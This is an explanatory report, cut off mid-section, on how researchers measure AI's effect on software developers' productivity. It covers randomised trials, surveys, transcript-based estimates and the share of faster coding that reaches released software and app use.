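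Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. Claude writes more than 80% of the code, so at most 160 of those lines would come from other sources, up to 1.6 times the 2024 total. This is approximate because the 80% share is for May, while the output figure covers the whole quarter.

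| Claude's true share of 800 lines | Lines from other sources (old total: 100) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 160 |
| 87.5% | 100 |
| 90% | 80 |
| 95% | 40 |

Claude's true share could be well above 80% because of the generated files and the gaps in attribution. If it is above 87.5%, other sources produce less code than before. So Anthropic's engineers may be typing more code than they did in 2024, or much less.

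The amount of useful work is harder to estimate, and opinions differ widely on how much the extra code AI produces is worth. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI lets people generate large amounts of low-value code with little effort. One reader replied that this would imply a steep fall in the quality of committed code, and expected productivity to rise at least fourfold.

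Daniotti and colleagues estimated that earlier AI tools had raised developers' quarterly contributions on GitHub by 3.6%, at a time when AI was writing about 29% of US developers' Python functions. Unless contributions also became much larger, most of the AI's code must have replaced code that people would otherwise have written. Agents could well have a different effect, because they can add work that nobody would have had time for.

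### What the additional lines contain

Anthropic itself says that eight times the lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. There are several reasons for this.

AI may write more lines of code than people do for the same functionality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used data from a trial in which developers could use AI on some tasks but not others. Among ten developers with both kinds of task, code for the tasks that allowed AI was 1.22 to 2.57 times as long (95% confidence interval). Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines to a 4.4-fold increase in comparable code.

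The trial used models from early 2025. Longer code probably cannot explain most of Anthropic's increase. Output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa thinks Claude was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and he has heard that later models' code is not much wordier. But he notes that very fast coding could leave researchers no time to read the code, which would make it more likely to become bloated.

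Some new code may later be deleted or reversed. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the same employees produced more after they started using agents. A Korean summary of the study reports that commits per engineer had risen 5.1-fold since December 2025, and that engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's code. If the rates are the same, deletions don't explain any of the difference between AI's output and people's.

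Code can survive without being useful, though, and much of this code is only a few months old. People may also be reading too little of it to notice what they should delete. Wilmers and colleagues found that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

Other AI-written code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Counting this as four years of saved labour would overstate the benefit, because Anthropic had evidently not thought the fixes worth that much of an engineer's time. Their value was presumably somewhere between four years of labour and the time the engineer spent supervising Claude.

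Much of the extra code is worth far less than the code developers used to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. If AI makes such code 25 times faster to produce, it can be worth producing even when it is only 4% as valuable as handwritten code. People may also ask for code because it is fun, even if the code is worth less than that.

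Anthropic averages its code over everyone who has contributed any in the past twelve months. If salespeople start submitting small changes, the average falls even if the engineers produce as much as before.

### From eight times the code to research output

Kwa uses an economic model to estimate how much more a researcher at Anthropic accomplishes with eight times the code. In the simplest version, output depends on code, C, and on all other work, N, such as planning and interpreting experiments:

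Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

If code grows by a factor of M and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This version fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other work at 1. When Kwa varies σ, the answer hardly changes, because researchers also change how they spend their time.

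| σ | Speed-up in coding that would produce 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use without more of the other work (σ = 0.5), researchers move most of their time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need coding to be 23 times faster, and they gain mainly from the time freed for other work. If code can easily replace other work (σ = 2), they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa notes that the results are nearly equal partly by luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to σ when code has grown about 7.4-fold.

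The estimate is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the middle of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it. The simple formula gives a gain of 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if β is 0.7.

If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If the code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. But the model assumes that AI helps only with code, which makes the estimate too low. Kwa's central figure is about 2.5, and he says that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

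A company's research would speed up less than its researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa borrows a formula in which progress grows with the 0.55 power of researchers' output, so a 2.83-fold gain per researcher would make research as a whole 1.77 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, even though engineers were merging several times as much code as before.

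Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate of their own gains. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should leave out most of the extra work that inflates a count of lines. But respondents had to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

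## Testing whether AI makes developers faster

Developers can't reliably judge how much time AI saves them, so researchers need to compare the same work with and without it. Timing one developer on the same task twice would be misleading, because a developer who has built the shopping app's currency converter by hand already knows the solution and would build it faster the second time even without AI. Researchers therefore assign many tasks or many people at random to one of two groups, with AI or without it, and compare the averages.

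### Designing the comparison

A trial can randomise either tasks or people. If it randomly decides for each task whether the developer may use AI, every developer works both with and without AI, so differences in skill largely cancel out. If it randomises people, one group may happen to contain more of the fast developers, so the trial needs many more people. However, a developer who has AI for weeks can reorganise the job around it, for example by running several agents at once, which is difficult for someone who must do half of the tasks without AI.

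Researchers can also give every developer the same task or let developers bring their own. In an early trial reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers all wrote a simple web server as quickly as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code the model learned from. Developers' own tasks are more realistic, but using them lets developers control which tasks enter the trial.

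Experiments can measure time, output or value. Time is the easiest to interpret, provided that developers define each task before random assignment. Counts of lines or pull requests can rise without any gain, for instance if developers with AI split the same work into smaller pieces. But saving time on a task may create more work for colleagues later. Borg (2025) tested for this with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and others then extended their code without AI. On this task, the second group worked modestly faster on code written with AI than on code written without it.

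Employers care most about value, but it is hard to measure. In a systematic review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) conclude that AI assistants can support productivity, but that studies differ too much in their settings and measures to support a simple answer that holds everywhere.

### Autocomplete at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, these companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time worked as autocomplete. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised completed pull requests per week by 26%.

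The estimate is imprecise despite the large sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Developers' output varies widely, and at Microsoft they completed no pull requests in nearly two thirds of the weeks. Many developers offered Copilot also ignored it. At Microsoft only 8.5% had signed up after two weeks, and the share rose to 42.5% only after two reminders five months later.

The researchers estimate the effect on people who use the tool essentially by dividing the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in use. Suppose Copilot use is 40 percentage points higher in the group with access, and that group completes 10% more pull requests. The estimated effect on users is then 10% / 0.4, or 25%. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies any chance difference in output between the groups by 2.5.

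The gain was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's result was statistically significant on its own. The combined figure gives more weight to more precise results, so Microsoft accounts for nearly two thirds of it. A simpler comparison ignores the random assignment and measures how much developers' output rose after they took up Copilot, relative to everyone else's. It gives a gain of only 6%, with much less noise, but it would mislead if developers tended to try Copilot when they were unusually busy or idle.

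The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests. At Accenture, the success rate of builds, which turn code into a runnable program, fell by 17%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it.

Microsoft had to end its experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the group without Copilot had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access.

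### METR's early-2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR tested stronger tools on much more experienced developers. They recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task.

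The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119. The developers had expected it to take 76 minutes, and after the trial they still believed it had taken 80. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 61 or 62. The developers judged reasonably well which tasks would take longer, but they wrongly expected AI to save time.

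The interval nearly reaches zero, so the study is only moderately strong evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence against their belief that AI saved them a fifth of their time.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The AI often lacked the unwritten knowledge that developers had built up about the project, and developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best.

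Kwa thinks inexperience with AI explains part of the result. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. But Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The developers may have kept using AI when it slowed them down, even though it was optional, because they expected it to help. Some also found working with AI less tiring, and may have accepted a slower pace for that reason.

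Measuring productivity by lines of code would have led to the opposite conclusion, that AI made developers faster. When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast the work would take. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so this is about 24% more lines per hour worked (1.47 / 1.19).

### How autocomplete can help while stronger tools slow people down

The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they tested different tools on different people and measured different things.

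| | Cui and colleagues | METR's early-2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | GitHub Copilot as autocomplete | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Developers | 4,867 employees, from beginners to managers | 16 experienced open-source developers |
| Code | Company software | Large projects they had known for years |
| Randomised | People and teams | Tasks |
| Outcome | Pull requests per week | Time per task |
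| Result | 26% more | 19% longer |

If pull requests stayed the same size and developers spent the same total hours on them, 26% more pull requests per week would mean 21% less time on each (1 / 1.26 = 0.79). Neither condition is certain. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep the size of its pull requests fairly stable, but they could not read the code. A developer who enjoys using Copilot might also spend more of the week coding.

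Experience probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, since newer employees gained more from Copilot and METR's developers lost more time on the code they knew best. An expert who already knows what change to make saves little by having a model write it and loses time checking the result. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

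### METR's late-2025 experiment

In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and younger projects. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. A coin flip again decided which tasks they could do with AI, but by then many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) gives separate results for the returning and the new developers.

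| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the experiment does not by itself show that AI saved time. The shift from 19% longer to 18% shorter is probably too large to be chance alone, but other things changed besides the tools.

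METR considers the results an unreliable guide to how much AI now speeds up developers, and thinks they probably understate the speedup. A growing number of developers refused to join or dropped out because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. The developers missing from the experiment were therefore likely to be those who expected the most from AI.

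Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. AI would cut the time for such a task by 90%, far more than the experiment's averages.

Developers left other tasks unfinished after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest ones, the average time without AI would look too short, and the time saved by AI would look too small.

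Agents also made it harder to record how long a task took. A developer might give an agent a task, work on something else for 40 minutes and then spend 20 minutes checking the result. It is unclear whether that task took 20 minutes or an hour. Completion times also don't measure the quality of the work, which some developers said differed between the two conditions, for instance because they wrote more tests or documentation in one.

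Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier. But it considers the experiment only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### How missing tasks lower the estimate

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 50% on the other half, so the true average saving is 30%. Now suppose the developer withholds two fifths of the tasks on which AI saves the most. The trial receives 50 tasks with a saving of 10% and 30 tasks with a saving of 50%:

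(50 × 10% + 30 × 50%) / 80 = 25%

The coin flip cannot correct this, because it only divides the tasks that the developer submits. Even a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of 25%.

| Share of high-saving tasks withheld | Average saving in the trial |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Two fifths | 25% |
| Four fifths | 17% |
| All | 10% |

The bias ranges from moderate, if developers withhold a few tasks, to severe, if they withhold most of the tasks that suit AI. METR's figure of 30% to 50% doesn't show how many tasks they withheld, because it is the share of developers who withheld at least some.

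*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to estimate how much the missing tasks could change the result. It estimates a time saving of 6% across all developers, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled the top end of those that remained, the overall saving would be about 20%.

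TFD uses assumptions that lean toward a large effect and does not present the 20% as a best guess. The figure could still be too low, because the data contain only tasks that developers were willing to do without AI. They offer little information about a job that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Developers are likely to become less willing to work without AI as agents improve, because they would lose more by giving it up. Trials may therefore miss more of the gain when it is growing fastest. METR has considered paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or returning to tasks set by researchers. Randomising developers rather than tasks would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but even fewer might agree to take part if they risked losing AI for the whole trial.

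### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal because they don't require anyone to stop using AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much more value they produced, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

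METR asked about value in three ways, because people find it hard to imagine their work without AI. Respondents estimated how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The time and fraction questions should have given matching answers, but they differed noticeably, so many respondents evidently had no firm figure in mind.

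The sample is also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while METR's employees and their contacts responded at much higher rates. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew that developers in the early-2025 trial had misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points. METR leans toward this explanation, but its staff may also have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

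Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the gain that developers in METR's trial believed they were getting while AI was actually slowing them down. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

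The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which suggests respondents believe their answers. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do, but that doesn't prove respondents exaggerate. Most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys came later, when the tools were much better. The only study METR knows of that surveyed and timed the same people on the same measure is its own early-2025 trial.

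### Why speed rises more than value

A threefold gain in speed can be consistent with a smaller gain in value, because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks cheap. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) separates three ways of measuring the gain. The gain on old tasks is the time saved on the work a person would do without AI. The gain on new tasks is the time saved on the work they choose when AI is available. The gain in value is how much more their work is worth. Under simplifying assumptions,

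gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

METR illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The same work now takes six hours, so the gain on old tasks is 8 / 6, or 33%. If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, they now finish four documents and eight pull requests a day. Without AI that would have taken 12 hours, so the gain on new tasks is 12 / 8, or 50%.

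The gain in value depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth. METR uses a formula in which both kinds of work matter and more of one only partly makes up for less of the other:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

The old day has a value of √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new day √(4 × 8) = 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The gap widens as AI gets better at some tasks than at others. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the engineer works 1.67 times as fast on the old mix of tasks and three times as fast on the new mix, but produces only 2.2 times the value. METR's survey shows roughly this pattern.

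A few hours of low-value work with AI can make a person seem much faster. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week having AI build a personal website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and works as before for the other 36. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours, so the academic appears 3.9 times as fast. But the website took four hours away from research, and it may be worth very little. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people do only because AI has made them quick.

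The ranking of the three measures holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. The early-2025 developers did not know how much AI helped. Someone who uses AI because it feels fast may produce less value than before while reporting a large gain in speed.

Even if AI really does make a developer's work more valuable, users may not get the full benefit. Demirer and colleagues find that much of the gain from AI is lost between the code and the finished software.

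### Estimating time saved from work records

Researchers can also estimate the time saved from the records that agents and developers leave. These records are easy to collect and cover ordinary work, and nobody has to work without AI to produce them. But they contain no direct evidence of how long the work would have taken by hand, so somebody has to estimate it.

METR estimated how much AI sped up seven of its technical staff, using 5,305 transcripts of their Claude Code sessions from January 2026. One language model summarised long transcripts. Another judged which parts of the work had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for them without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the employee had spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 times for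 one employee to about 13 times for another.

METR describes these figures as soft upper bounds, partly because the transcripts cover only tasks for which people chose Claude Code, presumably expecting it to help. The speedup may also apply to only part of the working day. An employee who works four times as fast for four hours and spends the other four in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight (4 × 4 + 4), an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

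The estimates of time without AI are probably too high as well. METR compared 34 of them with human estimates, and the model's were usually longer, typically by a factor of up to two or three. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user stopped without complaining. Its estimates were also based on a general software engineer, whereas employees mostly work on what they know best. The time with AI, counted in ten-minute periods, can leave out time that people spend reading an agent's work without typing, which would make them look faster still.

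Cadillac tasks inflate the result further. In one employee's sample of eight pull requests, work that the employee would not have done without AI accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight were estimated to take without it.

The transcripts also suggest that trials could underestimate AI by missing gains from supervising several agents in parallel. The employee with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's early-2025 trial mostly measured one task at a time, so it could hardly have detected such a gain. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, or it may mainly produce more low-value work.

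Epoch AI adapted the method to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. It had three language models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

| Quarter | Working days analysed | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
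|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, about one working day in twelve produced more than an engineer could have done by hand in 24 hours without sleep. That share was four times as high as in the second quarter of 2025 and almost twelve times as high as in the third quarter of 2025. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 was 2%, but it covers only 101 days, so it amounts to about two days.

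The three models' estimates put the pull requests in nearly the same order of size, but differed more on the number of hours. For the typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates are twice as high as they should be, a day that appears to contain 24 hours of work contains 12, which a determined engineer could manage without AI. The trend is therefore more reliable than the claim that any one day's work was impossible without AI.

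Epoch AI considers its figures an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently. The contributors also work on a coding agent, so they are probably better than most developers at using one.

### The lack of trials on late-2026 agents

As of early December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to compare developers using the latest coding agents with developers working without AI. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that every productivity study it reviews examined autocomplete or conversational tools. METR's late-2025 experiment did include agents, but those agents are now about a year old.

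The closest recent test avoids refusals by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

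This figure measures the gain from a better model. The gain over working by hand could be much larger or somewhat smaller, depending on whether Opus 4.6 itself helped or hindered. Researchers could in principle estimate it by linking a series of such comparisons back to a model they had tested against no AI. If one model made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand and its successor made them 1.8 times as fast again, they would be 2.7 times as fast in total. But errors would multiply too, and every comparison would have to use similar tasks. Making a script run faster suits AI unusually well because a computer can measure each attempt, so a gain of 1.8 times on that task may not carry over to work that people have to judge.

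## Following faster coding through to finished software

A trial can measure how much faster developers finish a task with AI, but users benefit only when the code reaches them. To learn how much of the gain reaches users, researchers have to follow the same developers or firms through every stage, from lines of code to software in use, and find where the gain shrinks. Comparing one company's lines of code with another's releases would not work, because the two companies may write different kinds of software and count their work differently.

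### The limit set by the rest of the work

Amdahl's law gives a rough first estimate. If coding takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and AI makes coding s times as fast while the other work takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding is 30% of the work and becomes three times as fast. A developer who used to spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week on coding now needs 4 hours for the same code. The other work still takes 28 hours, so the same week's work takes 32 hours and the developer is 1.25 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the work would still take 28 hours, so the speedup can't exceed 1.43 times.

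A 30% share for coding is realistic. In the survey behind Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?*, developers spent 32% of their working week writing or improving code, and another 35% on maintenance, testing and security. If AI made writing and improving code instant, the overall speedup would be limited to about 1.5 times. If it also made maintenance, testing and security instant, the limit would be about 3 times. Once coding is fast, extending AI to other work therefore helps more than speeding up coding further.

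The law also assumes that the other work does not grow. If reviewing and correcting AI-written code adds eight hours a week, the developer in the example saves no time.

By this reasoning, code and finished software should grow together, since a developer who works 25% faster produces 25% more of both. If code grows much more than finished software, some of the extra code must be wordier, waiting for review, or part of work that never reaches users.

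### Six stages of work on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues measured output at every stage from lines of code to releases for more than 100,000 developers. They combined public GitHub activity up to March 2026 with Microsoft's confidential records of who used GitHub Copilot. They dated autocomplete adoption from Copilot subscriptions in 2022, when a subscription included no other AI tool. They dated Claude Code adoption from the day a developer first saved a file of instructions that the agent reads automatically. Users of agents that work alone were easy to find because those agents open pull requests under recognisable names.

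Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, which can make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks, and opened a pull request on the matching date. The matched developer's activity came from exactly one year earlier, so someone who started using Claude Code in June 2025 is compared with a developer working in June 2024.

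They went back a year for two reasons. Many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have used it without leaving a trace, and those who really did not use it may have been less active in general. The drawback is that anything else that made activity grow faster in 2025 than in 2024 would look like an effect of AI.

The table shows the change in a developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Sync agents work while the developer watches, and "projects" means the number of different codebases a developer contributed to.

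| Stage | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Agents that work alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

The cumulative effect is about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These totals add up estimates for different people in different years, with autocomplete users adopting their tools in 2022 and agent users in 2025. The researchers did not follow any one group of developers through all three generations of tools.

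The gain shrinks at nearly every stage. The main exception is agents that work alone, which increased pull requests more than commits because they open pull requests themselves. The table has no release figure for these agents because they cannot publish releases.

### Whether the estimates are right

The percentages are averages across developers, so a small contributor counts as much as a large one. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. The least active quarter of developers gained most, with sync agents raising their commits by 217%, compared with 62% for the most active quarter. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier commits gives a gain of about 70%, rather than the 109% in the table.

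To check whether busy periods explain the results, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer). Both led to a burst of activity that soon faded, leaving no lasting effect for GitHub Pro and a 23% rise in commits for Docker. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper bound on the bias. A bias of that size would leave most of the 109% effect for sync agents intact, but even a small bias would matter for releases, where the whole effect is 20%.

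The release figures also cover the fewest developers. Calculating a percentage change requires at least one release before adoption, so the analysis drops most developers, including anyone who used AI to publish their first piece of software. Of the 17,346 Claude Code users in the commit sample, only 2,800 are in the release sample. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for Codex and GitHub's own sync agent were close to zero.

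Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits fell from an initial peak, levelled off, and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study, saw no later rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models mattered more than practice. If so, a new capability can change within weeks how much code people write, though far less of that change reaches released software.

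### How much one stage limits the next

The study's production model depends on two numbers: θ, a stage's dependence on the stage below, and σ, the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimated both from the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. The best fit was θ of about 0.75 and σ of about 0.25, which means people's work at each stage is very hard to replace with more code.

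With σ at 0.25 and human effort fixed, growth by a factor of A at one stage multiplies the next stage's output by

[θ/A³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

A simplified version with equal weights (θ = 0.5), chosen only for illustration, shows how tight this limit is. Doubling the AI-made input gives 0.5/8 + 0.5 = 0.5625, which raises output by about 21%. An unlimited supply of the input removes the first term and raises output by only 26%, so the first doubling achieves about four fifths of the possible gain.

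The estimated θ of 0.75 allows larger gains at a single stage, where doubling the input raises output by 43% and unlimited input raises it by 59%. But a gain in lines of code has to pass through five more stages before release. Applying the formula five times to autocomplete's 228% gives the following.

| Stage | Model | Measured for autocomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
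| Pull requests | +19% | +11% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% |

The model fits well, but with two adjustable numbers and only five results, the fit is not strong proof of the model. The model implies that an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by just 9.5%, so autocomplete had already come close to the maximum for a tool that only writes code. Unlimited pull requests, which are only two stages from release, could raise releases by 32%.

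If sync agents are assumed to help only with writing lines of code, the model predicts a 9% rise in releases, but the measured rise is 20%. The model also underpredicts files, commits and pull requests by roughly two thirds. Demirer and colleagues interpret these gaps as a sign that sync agents also help directly with later stages.

The elasticity estimate of 0.25 depends heavily on the steep drop between lines and files. If some of the extra lines are padding, less of the real gain is lost and the true elasticity is higher. Demirer and colleagues doubt that padding matters for autocomplete, because the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. They also describe the estimate as suggestive and the model as highly stylised, since it assumes the same θ and σ at every stage.

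### New apps without more use

A release matters little if nobody uses it, so Demirer and colleagues also tracked new apps in four marketplaces, excluding apps from large platform owners such as Apple and Google.

| Marketplace | New apps a month before agents spread | New apps a month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 (April) |
| Google Play Store | About 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 (mid-2026) |
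| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 (mid-2026) |

SourceForge, the fourth marketplace and an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration. Agents probably do not explain all the growth elsewhere. Growth in new Chrome extensions had already sped up in 2024, before agents were widely available. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020, and its recovery is modest compared with that decline.

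Total use of the new apps did not rise. The researchers added up the ratings (for Apple) or downloads (for Google Play and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Google Play were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and Chrome's total kept declining. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

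Demirer and colleagues argue that these figures rule out both new blockbusters and better matches between apps and users. The second conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new Apple apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that reach ten ratings still grows by a third. Some of these apps may suit people better than the ones they used before, without increasing the time anyone spends on a phone.

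The flat totals have two plausible explanations, and the data don't show which is right. The extra apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish an app without testing it properly or improving it after launch. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but compete for the same limited attention in search results and recommendations, in which case even a perfect coding agent would not raise total use.

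### Lines of code and completed work at 718 firms

GitHub's public projects leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves. Chen and Stratton studied this internal software with data from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps employers analyse their engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data include code, reviews, calendars, the use of AI tools, and issues, which are the tasks a team assigns and tracks in a program such as Jira.

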